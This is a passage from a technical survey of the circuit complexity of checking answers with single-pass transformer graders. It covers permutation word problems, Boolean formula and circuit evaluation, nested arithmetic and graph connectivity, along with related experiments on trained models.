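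The failure of one construction doesn't prove that a word problem is easy, but there are shallow circuits for solvable groups. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, sketch one for S3. Write each permutation of three objects as a rotation by k places, with k equal to 0, 1 or 2, followed by an optional flip that swaps two objects. Moving a flip past a rotation reverses the direction of the rotation. The total rotation of a word is therefore

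±k₁ ± k₂ ± … ± kₙ (modulo 3)

where the sign of each term is plus if an even number of flips comes before it and minus otherwise. A threshold circuit can count the flips before every position in parallel, then add up the signed rotations. The depth doesn't depend on n.

Barrington and Thérien proved in 1988 that the word problem of every solvable group is in TC0, as He and colleagues note. So a constant-depth threshold circuit can follow a ball among three or four cups, and the difficulty begins at five. Any non-solvable group can replace S5. *A Note on Barrington's Theorem* adds that the words may then be longer, up to B^d permutations, where the constant B depends on the group and can exceed 4. A5 keeps the factor of four because a, b and all the changes of cycle that the construction needs are even. It is also the smallest non-solvable group, and it turns out to be harder for graders than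 S5.

### A partial check by counting

A permutation is odd if an odd number of swaps produces it, and even otherwise. Multiplying permutations adds up their swaps, so the product of a word is odd exactly when the word contains an odd number of odd permutations. A threshold circuit can count these and check whether the proposed answer has the matching sign (even or odd). This check never rejects the right answer. Of the 119 wrong answers in S5, it rejects the 60 with the wrong sign and accepts the other 59.

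This can make a grader look more capable than it is. Suppose that half of the proposed answers in a test are right and the rest are wrong answers chosen at random. A grader that checks only the sign then gives the right verdict about 75 percent of the time, without composing anything. Its accuracy depends on the kinds of mistakes in the wrong answers. The check catches any answer that leaves out one swap, because that always changes the sign, but it misses wrong answers that come from carrying out two permutations in the wrong order, since the sign stays the same.

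Every permutation in A5 is even, so the sign check accepts all 59 wrong answers. Other kinds of counting don't help either. The sign sorts the elements of S5 into two classes, and the classes of the factors determine the class of their product. A5 has no such sorting except the two useless ones, which put all elements in one class or each element in its own class.

He and colleagues work out how often a TC0 circuit can compute the product of a long random word. Their comparison includes two solvable groups with 60 elements each, Z60 and A4×Z5. Z60 is the integers modulo 60 under addition. An element of A4×Z5 consists of an even permutation of four objects and a number modulo 5.

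| Group | Elements | Accuracy of guessing | Best accuracy of a shallow circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 60 | 1/60 | 1 |
| A4×Z5 | 60 | 1/60 | 1 |
| S5 | 120 | 1/120 | 1/60 |
| A5 | 60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

The last two rows omit an error term that shrinks to zero as words get longer, and they assume a version of the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. Under that assumption, a shallow circuit can use the sign to double the accuracy of guessing in S5 but can do no better, and in A5 it can't beat guessing.

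### Random words are as hard as any

For permutations, a trick with random elements extends the hardness from a few contrived words to typical ones. Take any word g₁, …, gₙ, choose random permutations r₀, r₁, …, rₙ from the same group, and replace each gᵢ by

rᵢ₋₁⁻¹·gᵢ·rᵢ

In the product of the new word, each of r₁, …, rₙ₋₁ stands next to its inverse and cancels, leaving r₀⁻¹·y·rₙ, where y is the product of the original word. The new word is equally likely to be any word of length n, whatever the original word was. If a solver finds the product of the new word, multiplying it by r₀ on the left and rₙ⁻¹ on the right gives y.

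Suppose a TC0 circuit computes the correct product for 90 percent of random words. A larger TC0 circuit can make many randomized copies of any given word, solve them in parallel and take the most common answer. With polynomially many copies, the chance of an error is so small that one choice of random permutations works for every word of that length. Building this choice into the circuit eliminates the errors. So if no TC0 circuit solves every word, none solves 90 percent of random words at every length.

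*Shielding circuits with groups* (Miles and Viola, 2014) lowers the figure from 90 percent to chance. Miles and Viola wanted to protect cryptographic hardware against attackers who can measure a simple property of the bits on its wires. Their protected circuits represent each bit by a random word over A5 whose product is e for 0 and a fixed permutation α for 1. The protection works only if attackers can't use their measurement to distinguish the two kinds of word.

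Their theorem for threshold circuits assumes that TC0 ≠ NC1. Under this assumption, for every k there are infinitely many lengths n at which any TC0 circuit of size at most nᵏ accepts random words with a fixed product α in A5 at nearly the same rate as completely random words. The two rates differ by at most n^(−k) for every α. At these lengths, such a grader, given a random word and either its true product or a wrong one, therefore does almost no better than chance.

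The proof assumes a circuit that can distinguish the two kinds of word and uses it to compute an arbitrary NC1 function f:

1. Given an input x, Barrington's theorem produces a word over A5 whose product is α if f(x) = 1 and e if f(x) = 0.
2. Random permutations turn this word into polynomially many random words with the same product. For this the two ends stay as they are, without r₀ and rₙ.
3. The distinguishing circuit runs on all these words at once, and threshold gates count how many it accepts.
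4. The circuit accepts words with product α at a different rate from words with product e, so the count reveals f(x).

Every step fits into constant depth, so TC0 would contain all of NC1.

A group with a sign, such as S5, wouldn't give this protection. Miles and Viola point out that a parity count distinguishes words in S5 with a fixed product from completely random words, because only the random words vary in sign.

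The theorem's proof fixes a lucky choice of random permutations for each length but gives no algorithm for finding it. The theorem therefore needs the non-uniform form of the conjecture, in which TC0 and NC1 differ even when the circuits for different lengths may be unrelated. This is a stronger assumption than the uniform form. The theorem guarantees infinitely many hard lengths, but it doesn't identify them or cover all long words.

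He and colleagues cover all sufficiently large lengths by assuming that every TC0 family fails on some word of each such length. This seems to add little to the standard conjecture. A solver for long words also works on short ones, because they can be padded with the identity. If easy lengths kept appearing with at most polynomial gaps between them, every length would therefore be easy. So the standard conjecture could be true and the stronger one false only if the gaps between easy lengths exceeded every polynomial.

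It also matters that the words are uniformly random. He and colleagues consider words over A5 in which at most three permutations differ from the identity e. A threshold circuit can find them by counting, then look up their product in a table. Real pages may resemble these words more than random ones if most of their lines don't change the relevant objects.

### Chess moves and shuffled cups

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show that working out the position at the end of a chess game can require composing permutations. Their version of chess uses source-target notation, which gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. A black rook starts on a8 and four black queens on b8 to e8, and these five pieces are the objects to permute. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays

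a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8, a6–a8

while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Similar moves swap any other pair. Each permutation in a word thus becomes a fixed list of at most 48 moves, counting both sides. At the end, the rook is on a8 exactly when the product of the word returns the first object to its place. Checking a claim about the final position is therefore NC1-hard. The starting position can arise in an ordinary game, and all the moves are legal. The construction only ignores the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw.

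The difficulty depends on the notation. Standard chess notation shows which piece moves, so "Rc7" records a rook's move to c7. Black has only one rook here, so Black's last move beginning with R gives the rook's square. A constant-depth circuit can find that move without composing permutations. For chess in general, Merrill and colleagues say only that standard notation may make tracking easier.

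In a story by Merrill and colleagues, five people each hold a coin. All the coins are dimes except Carl's, and the people make trades such as "Alice and Carl trade coins". Finding the odd coin after many trades is the cup problem again, as is finding a value after a program has swapped variables many times. A 2023 test of entity tracking by Kim and Schuster looks similar, but according to Merrill and colleagues its format isn't NC1-complete. A text with many moving objects therefore isn't necessarily hard to check.

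Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, extend the reduction to video. They ask whether k identical-looking objects are all back in their original places at the end. Between consecutive frames, each object must move less than half the smallest distance between objects, so an ideal observer can always tell which object went where. Each pair of consecutive frames defines a permutation, and the task is to compose these permutations. Conversely, a video can show any sequence of swaps between neighbouring objects. The task is NC1-complete for every fixed k of at least 5. If the objects look different, the task only requires finding the right one in the last frame, which AC0 circuits can do.

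Liu and Lee also tested video models on 100 synthetic clips of cups or cards, each with three identical objects and five swaps in about 12 seconds. Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.6V-Flash scored 34 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 80 percent on an older set of real recordings, but it scored 31 percent when Liu and Lee kept only the 65 clips with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap. Many of the other clips had transparent or distinctive cups, or no swaps.

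We can infer little about circuit depth from these scores, even though the theorem and the test appear in the same paper. Three cups correspond to S3, whose word problem is in TC0. The models also did no better than chance with two cups, where they only needed to know whether the number of swaps was odd, and their scores dropped sharply after a single swap. Several of them wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the limit on single-pass graders didn't apply to them. Liu and Lee found that the Gemini models often wrote coherent lists of swaps that didn't match the video. The models mostly failed to see the swaps, so the test didn't measure how well they could compose them.

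### What trained transformers do with words

Merrill and colleagues ran an experiment in 2024 that avoids the problem of perception, because each group element is a single token. They trained small models on words from Z60, A4×Z5 and A5. All three groups have 60 elements, so the vocabulary size and the chance of guessing right are the same, and only the multiplication differs. The models had to give the product of every prefix, which provides much more feedback than the final product alone. For each word length, the researchers recorded the fewest layers with which a model exceeded 90 percent accuracy.

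Transformers needed more layers for longer words from A5, as the theory predicts. But they also needed more layers for longer words from A4×Z5, which is solvable, so its word problem has constant-depth threshold circuits and is in TC0. Only Z60, the commutative group, did not require more layers as the words got longer. Since a problem in TC0 produced the same pattern as A5, the experiment can't confirm that A5 is hard because its word problem is NC1-complete. One-layer recurrent networks, which update a stored state token by token, learned all three groups at every length tested.

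Merrill and colleagues suggest that fixed-depth transformers either can't express the shallow circuit for A4×Z5 or have trouble learning it.

He et al. have newer results on the same groups. They trained four-layer transformers to answer without intermediate text. On words of 128 elements, the transformers got every product right in Z60 but only a quarter of them in A4×Z5. Counting alone would also get a quarter right, because it determines the product only up to commutators, which leaves four candidates in A4×Z5. He et al. conclude that training didn't find the shallow circuit for the rest of the computation, though their result doesn't rule out the possibility that the model couldn't express it.

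Li and colleagues studied what trained models compute internally. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 models, two families of small language models, on a million words, each made of 100 permutations from S3 or S5. As in the 2024 experiment, the models had to predict the product after every element. In probing, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the product, or only its sign, from the vectors at a given layer. In patching, they changed the first permutation of the word, then restored the original vectors at some positions in one layer and checked whether the original answer returned. This shows which positions still matter at that layer.

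Almost all the models learned one of two methods. The simpler is a scan, in which each layer doubles the stretch of the word that a position has multiplied together:

- after layer 1, a position holds the product of the last 2 permutations
- after layer 2, it holds the product of the last 4
- after layer l, it holds the product of the last 2^l

A word of 100 permutations needs seven such layers. The transformer's layers correspond to the levels of the tree used to show that the word problem is in NC1. The other method first computes the sign of the product, using attention heads that pick out the odd permutations, and then finds the rest of the product with a scan.

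Li and colleagues found no evidence that models follow the word one step per layer. They also found no model that used the constant-depth method for S3, which needs only counting. Depth may therefore have grown for the solvable group A4×Z5 in the 2024 experiment because training tends to find the scan, even where a shallower method is available. The scan works for every group but needs more layers for longer words. This evidence is only suggestive, because S3 is much smaller than A4×Z5.

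The method also affects how a model fails. Both kinds of model stayed almost perfectly accurate up to roughly the length of their training words, then got worse abruptly. Models that computed the sign first kept getting the sign right at lengths where they no longer got the permutation right. On long words, a grader built on such a model would check only the sign. It would still catch about half of the random wrong answers, so a few spot checks might not reveal that it was no longer composing the permutations.

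Which method a model learns depends partly on chance, since changing only the order of the training examples could change which one it learned. GPT-2 models learned each method about half the time. Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan if they had first been trained on ordinary text, and the sign-first method if they started from random weights. The plain scan usually generalized better to longer words.

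The depth limit is much less severe with a scan than with one step per layer. Forty swaps need six doublings, and a million need twenty. He and colleagues tested transformers without intermediate text on long words over A5 and found that they stayed correct for about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. These lengths are all far more than one element per layer, but at each depth the transformers still made errors further into the word.

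Those transformers had trained only on word problems. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters the A5 problem in words, without letting them reason in writing. No model scored above 3 percent, even when composing only four elements. The models did no better on the two solvable groups, so the NC1-completeness of the A5 problem can't explain the failure. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use anything like the scan when they follow events in ordinary text.

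## Evaluating Boolean formulas and circuits

Following a page of swaps is hard because the page is one long chain. A check can also be hard because its parts are nested. Suppose a shop gives a discount to buyers who are students or over 65, except to students who already have another discount. With x for "is a student", y for "is over 65" and z for "has another discount", the rule is the Boolean formula

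((x ∨ y) ∧ (¬(x ∧ z)))

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". For a young student without another discount, x = 1, y = 0 and z = 0, and the formula becomes ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (¬(1 ∧ 0))). Working from the inside out, this reduces to (1 ∧ (¬0)), then to (1 ∧ 1), then to 1, so the buyer gets the discount.

The formula value problem is to evaluate a Boolean formula once every variable has a value. A grader must solve this problem to check a proposed answer to a satisfiability question. Satisfiability is the best-known problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have witnesses that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. But polynomial time allows far more computation than a single pass, and whether one pass is enough to evaluate the formula depends on how the question presents it.

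The easiest form to check is a list of clauses, each an "or" of variables and negated variables. The proposed values must make every clause true, and an AC0 circuit can test all the clauses at once. The discount rule has two clauses, (x ∨ y) and (¬x ∨ ¬z).

Some formulas have no short list of equivalent clauses. The formula (x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ … ∨ (xₙ ∧ yₙ) needs 2ⁿ clauses, one for every way of picking one variable from each pair, which is about a trillion for n = 40. For formulas like this, the grader has to handle the nesting directly.

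### Deeply nested formulas

If the nesting never goes beyond some fixed number of levels, a constant-depth circuit can evaluate the formula one level at a time. But a formula with n symbols, not counting brackets, can be as lopsided as

(1 ∧ (0 ∨ (1 ∧ (0 ∨ …))))

which has about n/2 levels. A circuit that worked from the inside out would need linear depth.

Philip Spira found a way around this in 1971. Every large formula F contains a subformula G with roughly one third to two thirds of its symbols. Let F₁ be F with G replaced by 1, and F₀ be F with G replaced by 0. Then

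F = (G ∧ F₁) ∨ (¬G ∧ F₀)

The three parts G, F₁ and F₀ don't depend on each other's values, so a circuit can evaluate them in parallel. Each is at most about two thirds as long as F. The parts can be split repeatedly in the same way, and each round of splitting adds three levels to the circuit. A formula of 1,000 symbols needs about 17 rounds, or about 50 levels instead of up to 500.

This shows that every formula has an equivalent one of logarithmic depth. It doesn't put the formula value problem in NC1, because one circuit has to handle all formulas of a given length, and the best places to split differ between formulas. According to *An optimal parallel algorithm for formula evaluation* (Buss, Cook and colleagues, 1990), a direct search for these places seems to need depth of about log² n. Later algorithms reduced this to log n · log log n. In *The Boolean formula value problem is in ALOGTIME*,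 Buss (1987) finally reached log n and showed that the problem is NC1-complete.

The later proof by Buss and colleagues uses a game between two players. The Pebbler first claims that the whole formula is 1. In each round the Pebbler also claims a value for a medium-sized subformula, and the Challenger either disputes the new claim or accepts it and keeps disputing the old one. Either way, the disputed part shrinks by at least a third, until only one operator remains, with input values the players have already fixed. The Pebbler can win by making only true claims if the formula is true, and the Challenger can win by always disputing a false claim if it is false. A circuit can evaluate all possible games in parallel, with an OR gate for each choice by the Pebbler and an AND gate for each choice by the Challenger.

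The circuit still has to find the subformulas. Naming a position in the text takes about log n bits, and doing so every round would return the depth to log² n. Buss and colleagues therefore rewrite the formula so that each operator follows its operands and the longer operand comes first. This rewriting requires only counting. They then restrict each round to a stretch of text half as long as the one before, containing at most four candidate positions. Ten bits are enough to record a round, the game lasts at most log₂ n + 1 rounds, and at the end the circuit calculates the positions from the record.

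The other half of NC1-completeness, that every problem in NC1 reduces to the formula value problem, is easier. Any problem in NC1 has circuits of depth at most c·log₂ n for some constant c. Copying every shared gate once for each use turns such a circuit into a formula with at most 2^(c·log₂ n) = nᶜ leaves. The shape of this formula depends only on n, so an AC0 circuit can translate an input x by writing its bits at the right leaves. The value of the resulting formula is the answer for x. A constant-depth threshold circuit for the formula value problem would therefore give one for every problem in NC1, including the cup problem. By Barrington's theorem, such a circuit for the cup problem would also give one for the formula value problem.

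The operators add little to the difficulty of evaluating a formula. Lange's *The Boolean Formula Value Problem as Formal Language* writes formulas using only brackets. The empty string is true, and the string (u)v is false if u and v are both true, and true otherwise. So () is false, (()) is true and ()(()) is false. Every balanced string of brackets is a formula, and the only operation, "not both", can express "and", "or" and "not". Checking that the brackets balance is in TC0, but checking that the formula they encode is true is NC1-complete.

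### Pointers and shared gates

A question can also present the discount rule as a list of gates, in any order:

- g₃ = ¬g₂
- g₁ = x ∨ y
- g₄ = g₁ ∧ g₃
- g₂ = x ∧ z

The names act as pointers from one line to another. Jenner, McKenzie and Torán (1997), in *A Note on the Hardness of Tree Isomorphism*, note that this change makes the formula value problem L-complete, and so harder than for nested text unless NC1 = L. Counting brackets in nested text shows which operators enclose a given symbol, but in a shuffled list the only obvious way to find them is to follow the pointers, here from g₂ to g₃ to g₄. Jenner and colleagues add that converting a list into nested text is complete for the functions computable in logarithmic memory.

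Logarithmic memory is enough to evaluate a formula because an algorithm can move through it storing only the current gate and the last value it computed. At an ∧ gate, it evaluates the first input. If this is 0, the gate is 0. If it is 1, the gate has the same value as the second input, so the algorithm can discard the first. The same method works for ∨ with 0 and 1 exchanged.

So far each gate has fed only one other gate. If several gates may use the same gate's value, the list describes a circuit, and finding its output is the circuit value problem. Sharing can make a circuit far shorter than the equivalent formula. If each of 40 gates uses the previous one twice, the number of leaves in the formula doubles 40 times, to about a trillion.

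Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that the circuit value problem is P-complete. The idea is to represent a computer's run as a grid, with one row for each time step and one column for each memory cell. In a simple machine model, the content of a cell depends only on that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier, so a small fixed circuit can compute it. Copies of this circuit, one for each grid entry, form a polynomial-size circuit with the same output as the machine. This circuit is regular enough for AC0 circuits to construct its description, and the encyclopedia entry *Circuit value problem* describes the problem as P-complete even under such weak reductions. An ordinary computer can solve the circuit value problem in linear time by evaluating each gate after its inputs.

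The same task, checking proposed values for the variables, therefore ranges from AC0 to P-complete:

| How the question presents the condition | Complexity of checking proposed values |
|---|---|
| A list of clauses | in AC0 |
| A formula as nested text | NC1-complete |
| A formula as a shuffled list of gates | L-complete |
| A circuit with shared gates | P-complete |

A witness for an NP problem can thus be checkable in polynomial time and still be too hard for a single-pass grader. For circuits, a perfect single-pass grader would put all of P in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer that evaluates a circuit written in its prompt does not contradict this, because it needs more layers for deeper circuits.

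### A witness that lists every gate's value

A longer witness can make the check easy again. Grigori Tseitin showed in the 1960s how to turn any circuit into a short list of clauses by giving each gate a variable of its own. The clauses require each gate's variable to agree with the gate's inputs. For the discount rule they are:

| Gate | Clauses |
|---|---|
| g₁ = x ∨ y | (¬g₁ ∨ x ∨ y), (g₁ ∨ ¬x), (g₁ ∨ ¬y) |
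| g₂ = x ∧ z | (g₂ ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬z), (¬g₂ ∨ x), (¬g₂ ∨ z) |
| g₃ = ¬g₂ | (g₃ ∨ g₂), (¬g₃ ∨ ¬g₂) |
| g₄ = g₁ ∧ g₃ | (g₄ ∨ ¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₃), (¬g₄ ∨ g₁), (¬g₄ ∨ g₃) |
| the output is 1 | (g₄) |

For the student without another discount, the full witness x = 1, y = 0, z = 0, g₁ = 1, g₂ = 0, g₃ = 1, g₄ = 1 makes all twelve clauses true.

Now suppose the student has another discount, so z = 1. The correct values are g₁ = 1, g₂ = 1, g₃ = 0 and g₄ = 0. Suppose a witness claims g₄ = 1 instead. If it leaves g₃ at 0, the clause (¬g₄ ∨ g₃) fails. If it changes g₃ to 1 but leaves g₂ at 1, (¬g₃ ∨ ¬g₂) fails. If it also changes g₂ to 0, (g₂ ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬z) fails. A false claim about the output always violates at least one clause, and each clause involves a single gate.

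An AC0 circuit can check all the clauses in parallel, as it can for a condition originally in clause form. The depth of the circuit being evaluated doesn't matter, nor does the sharing of gates, since a gate that feeds ten others still has one value in the witness. A circuit with 100 inputs and 10,000 gates needs a witness of 10,100 bits instead of 100, and whoever writes it can compute the extra bits in linear time.

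The numbering of the gates matters because the grader has to rule out loops, which is easy if each gate may use only lower-numbered gates. If the list contained g₁ = g₂ ∧ g₂ and g₂ = g₁ ∧ g₁, for example, setting both gates to 0 or both to 1 would satisfy the clauses. For a formula written as nested text, the grader also has to match brackets to find each operator's operands. This takes threshold gates, so the check is in TC0 rather than AC0.

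Tseitin's clauses, combined with Ladner's grid, give every problem in NP a form of witness that AC0 circuits can check. This witness lists the content of every cell at every step of the polynomial-time algorithm that checks the original, shorter witness. So if a single-pass grader can't check a particular NP witness, it is because the witness leaves out intermediate values.

### Arithmetic and questions with several parts

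Numerical expressions are at least as hard as Boolean ones. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, consider expressions with brackets and the operations +, −, × and ÷, where all numbers are integers modulo a prime p. They translate a Boolean formula into such an expression by three rules:

- ¬a becomes 1 − a
- a ∧ b becomes a × b
- a ∨ b becomes 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

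If a and b are 0 or 1, so are the results, whatever the prime is. The discount formula with x = 1, y = 0 and z = 0 becomes

(1 − (1 − 1) × (1 − 0)) × (1 − 1 × 0) = 1

The rule for ∨ inserts symbols at the edges of its operands, so the translation must find matching brackets. A threshold circuit can compute the nesting level at every position by subtracting the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones, and the partner of an opening bracket is the next closing bracket at the same level. The translation is in TC0 rather than AC0. A TC0 translation is weak enough here, because following it with a TC0 evaluation would still be in TC0.

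Feng and colleagues derive their Theorem 3.1 from this. If TC0 ≠ NC1, then for every prime p, every number of layers L and every polynomial Q, there is a length n at which no log-precision transformer with L layers and vectors of at most Q(n) numbers can evaluate all expressions. The answer has only p possible values, so by the parallel-copies proof, checking a proposed value is as hard as computing it. Feng and colleagues also prove the same kind of limit for solving systems of linear equations modulo p, but checking a proposed solution is in TC0, as it is for rational systems.

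Questions in ordinary language can be nested too. For example, finding the US state whose highest mountain is the lowest requires first finding the highest mountain in each state. Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, model such questions as trees in which each node has a vector of small integers. A leaf's answer is its own vector. Any other node's answer is the one among its children's answers that has the largest dot product with the node's vector.

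Boolean formulas are a special case. Let (1, 0) stand for true and (0, 1) for false. A node with the vector (0, 1) has dot product 1 with a false child and 0 with a true one, so its answer is false if any child is false, which makes it an "and". A node with the vector (1, 0) computes "or". Negation takes a few extra nodes. The translation is again in TC0, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed number of layers is enough for all trees.

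Transformers can answer these questions if the number of layers can grow with the tree's depth. In Yehudai and colleagues' construction, each token holds a node's vector, its level in the tree, and identifiers for the node and its parent. In each layer, the deepest unanswered nodes attend to their best-matching children and copy the answers, then serve as leaves for the next layer. A tree with L levels, including the leaf level, takes L − 1 layers. The lower bound for unlimited nesting does not show that the question about mountains is hard, because that question has only two levels of sub-questions.

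The construction's input already identifies every node's parent, which a transformer grading plain text would have to work out first. Yehudai and colleagues also describe the required depth as logarithmic in the number of nodes, but this holds only for balanced trees. In a lopsided tree, the number of levels can be proportional to the number of nodes. Buss's circuits have logarithmic depth even for lopsided trees, but they have many more gates than the tree has nodes, so they don't directly give a transformer with one token per node.

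### What is proved without the conjecture

All these lower bounds assume that TC0 differs from NC1 or a larger class. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026), in *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, look for results that don't need such an assumption. They study software that estimates which concepts a student has mastered. The concepts form a tree, and in their main model a student masters a concept by mastering a majority of its prerequisites. Determining whether the student has mastered the root concept means taking a majority at each level of the tree, from the leaves up.

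This computation is in NC1 if every concept has the same fixed number of prerequisites and the tree is balanced. Liu and colleagues point out that proving it to be outside TC0 would separate TC0 from NC1. They also cite an unconditional result for monotone threshold circuits, which have no NOT gates and no negative weights. Work by Andrew Yao and by Johan Håstad and Mikael Goldmann around 1990 established it for trees with alternating levels of "all prerequisites" and "any prerequisite". For every t ≥ 2, there is such a tree with t levels of gates for which monotone threshold circuits of depth t − 1 need exponential size, at least exp(n^(c/t)) for some constant c > 0.

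Monotone circuits are a natural model of prerequisites, since learning more should never make a student less ready. But transformers have negative weights, so the result doesn't apply to them. It is also poor evidence that transformers would fail on these trees, because each tree has a fixed number of levels and AC0 circuits can therefore evaluate it. Håstad and Goldmann also note that general threshold circuits can do so with much less depth than monotone ones.

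The usual conjecture is enough to rule out single-pass graders for recursive majority, because the problem is NC1-complete. Liu and colleagues observe that the majority of a, b and 0 is a ∧ b, and the majority of a, b and 1 is a ∨ b. They use this only to extend the monotone result, but it can also be used to prove completeness. Every problem in NC1 has formulas of logarithmic depth in which negation applies only to input bits. Replacing each ∧ and ∨ with a majority that has a constant third input, and padding the short branches, turns such a formula into a balanced majority tree. Its leaves are input bits, negated input bits and constants, so an AC0 circuit can compute them.

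### What trained transformers do with nested expressions

Feng and colleagues trained transformers with three to five layers to output the value of an arithmetic expression directly. The expressions had four to six operators, and each training set had a million examples. Accuracy was mostly below 60 percent on this task and three others, including linear equations. It usually rose with the number of layers and fell as the problems got longer. The theorem can't explain these failures, because an expression with six operators has at most six levels, and a transformer with enough layers could evaluate one level at a time. The models were either too small or failed to learn a method they could have expressed.

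Liu and colleagues studied what a model learns instead. They trained a four-layer transformer with about 800,000 parameters on majority trees in which each node has three children and each leaf is randomly 0 or 1. For comparison, they trained a simple network that received only the fraction of leaves equal to 1. In another experiment, they marked the end of every subtree in the input and trained the transformer to predict each subtree's value as well as the root's.

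| Levels of majorities | Leaves | Accuracy from the fraction of ones | Transformer | Transformer also trained on subtrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 81 | 75.7% | 75.8% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 243 | 70.6% | 70.7% | 77.2% |
| 6 | 729 | 68.3% | 68.4% | 68.7% |

When trained only on the root's value, the transformer was no more accurate than a rule that counts the ones. Shuffling the leaves often changes the true answer but didn't change the model's accuracy, so it had apparently learned to ignore the tree's structure. Such a grader would give the right verdict on four out of five small trees without evaluating any of them, much as a grader for permutations can do well by checking only the sign. Marking the subtrees in the input didn't help unless the model also had to predict their values. When it did, shuffling the leaves lowered its accuracy on four-level trees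 by 33 points, which suggests that it was using the structure.

The four-layer transformer succeeded on trees with up to four levels of majorities, which fits the construction that evaluates one level per layer. On trees with six levels, it predicted only 53 percent of subtree values correctly, even though two thirds of those subtrees have just three leaves. A single layer should be enough for these, so training seems to have failed before the number of layers became the limit. Both experiments used small models trained from scratch on one kind of problem, so the accuracy of large language models on nested expressions could be quite different.

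## Deciding whether a graph is connected

Suppose a page lists equations between names in no particular order, among them k = b, a = f and f = k, and the proposed answer is that a = b. To check this, a grader has to find a chain of equations that leads from a to b. The next equation in the chain could be anywhere on the page, whereas brackets in nested text show where each part belongs.

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and links between pairs of them, called edges. In the example, the names are the vertices and the equations are the edges. The connectivity problem is to decide whether a path of edges leads from a given vertex s to a given vertex t. The graph is undirected if every edge works both ways, as an equation does. In a directed graph, each edge works only one way, like the statement that one user group is a member of another. The problem is then usually called reachability.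 Both problems have yes-or-no answers, so checking an answer given without a proof is as hard as finding it.

### Undirected and directed graphs

An algorithm with O(log n) bits of memory can store a few vertices, but not all the ones it has visited, so it may keep returning to the same ones. In undirected graphs, a random walk avoids this problem. Romas Aleliunas and co-authors showed in 1979 that a random walk of polynomial length very probably visits every vertex connected to its start. The algorithm has to store only the current vertex and a step count.

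Omer Reingold proved in 2005 that the randomness is unnecessary. His algorithm transforms the graph without changing which vertices are connected. In the new graph, each vertex has a constant number of edges, and connected vertices are at most O(log n) steps apart. A route of that length takes only O(log n) bits to write down, so the algorithm can try all routes in turn in logarithmic space, which puts undirected connectivity in L.

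Deciding connectivity is also hard for L. An algorithm with O(log n) bits of memory has polynomially many states, even if each state includes a step counter. The reduction makes each state a vertex and joins it to the state that follows it on the given input. Each state has at most one successor because the algorithm is deterministic, and the step counter rules out loops, so each connected component contains exactly one final state. If all accepting runs end in the same state, the starting state is connected to that state exactly when the algorithm accepts. Each edge depends on at most one input bit, so an AC0 circuit can list the edges.

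The same construction shows that directed reachability is hard for NL. An algorithm that guesses may have several possible next states, and it accepts if some path of one-way edges leads from the starting state to the accepting state. The problem is also in NL, because an algorithm can guess a path one vertex at a time, storing only the current vertex and a step count.

A perfect single-pass grader for undirected connectivity would put all of L in TC0, so TC0, NC1 and L would be the same class. A perfect single-pass grader for directed reachability would make NL equal to them too. The claim that no such grader exists is therefore safer for these problems than for the cup problem.

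A constant-depth circuit can check for paths of bounded length. It first finds all pairs of vertices at most two steps apart, then at most four, and so on. For each pair, a round needs an AND gate for every possible midpoint and an OR gate over the midpoints. Three rounds cover every chain of up to eight group memberships. A graph of 1,000 vertices may need ten rounds, and the number of rounds grows with log n, where n is the number of vertices. This is why transformers whose depth grows at that rate can decide connectivity.

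Deciding whether t comes after s in a single chain is L-complete when the chain's links are listed in shuffled order. This problem reduces to the two-chain task from *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The reduction adds a vertex to the end of the chain, in case t is last, then makes two copies of the chain and swaps the links that leave the two copies of t, so that each leads into the other copy. A walk from s in copy 1 ends in copy 2 if it passes t, and in copy 1 otherwise. The two-chain task is therefore L-hard, and TC0 ≠ L is enough to rule out a perfect single-pass solver.

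However, the theorem about this task guarantees an error on only one input among all arrangements of two chains of length n. The guaranteed error rate is therefore only 1/((2n)!·2(n − 1)), or about one in 4 × 10¹⁹ for n = 10.

### Permutations as columns of nodes

The cup problem is a special case of connectivity. A word of n permutations of five objects can be drawn as a graph with n + 1 columns of five nodes each. An edge joins node j in column i to the node in column i + 1 where the i-th permutation sends j. If the word is "swap 1 and 3, then swap 3 and 5", the path from node 1 in the first column goes to node 3 in the second and node 5 in the third, as the ball does.

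Permutations are one-to-one, so the graph consists of five separate paths, each with one node in every column, and it doesn't matter whether the edges are directed. Finding which node in the last column is connected to node 1 in the first column solves the cup problem. An AC0 circuit can construct the graph because each edge depends on a single permutation, so connectivity is NC1-hard even for graphs five nodes wide.

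Miles and Viola's conditional result that random words are hard for single-pass graders also applies to column graphs built from random elements of A5. This is far stronger than the result for the two-chain task, which guarantees only that a grader errs on at least one input.

For any fixed width, the problem is in NC1. Two columns of five nodes can be linked in only 2²⁵ ways, so the circuit that multiplies permutations in pairs also works with a larger fixed table. With three or four nodes per column and one-to-one links, the problem is in TC0, because S3 and S4 are solvable.

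The problem moves to a higher complexity class when the columns can grow with the input. Five nodes per column are enough to record which cup holds the ball, while polynomially many can record the full state of an algorithm that uses O(log n) bits of memory. If each node has one edge to the next column, the graph can represent a deterministic run, and the problem is L-complete. If a node may have several such edges, all one-way, the graph can represent guesses, and the problem is NL-complete.

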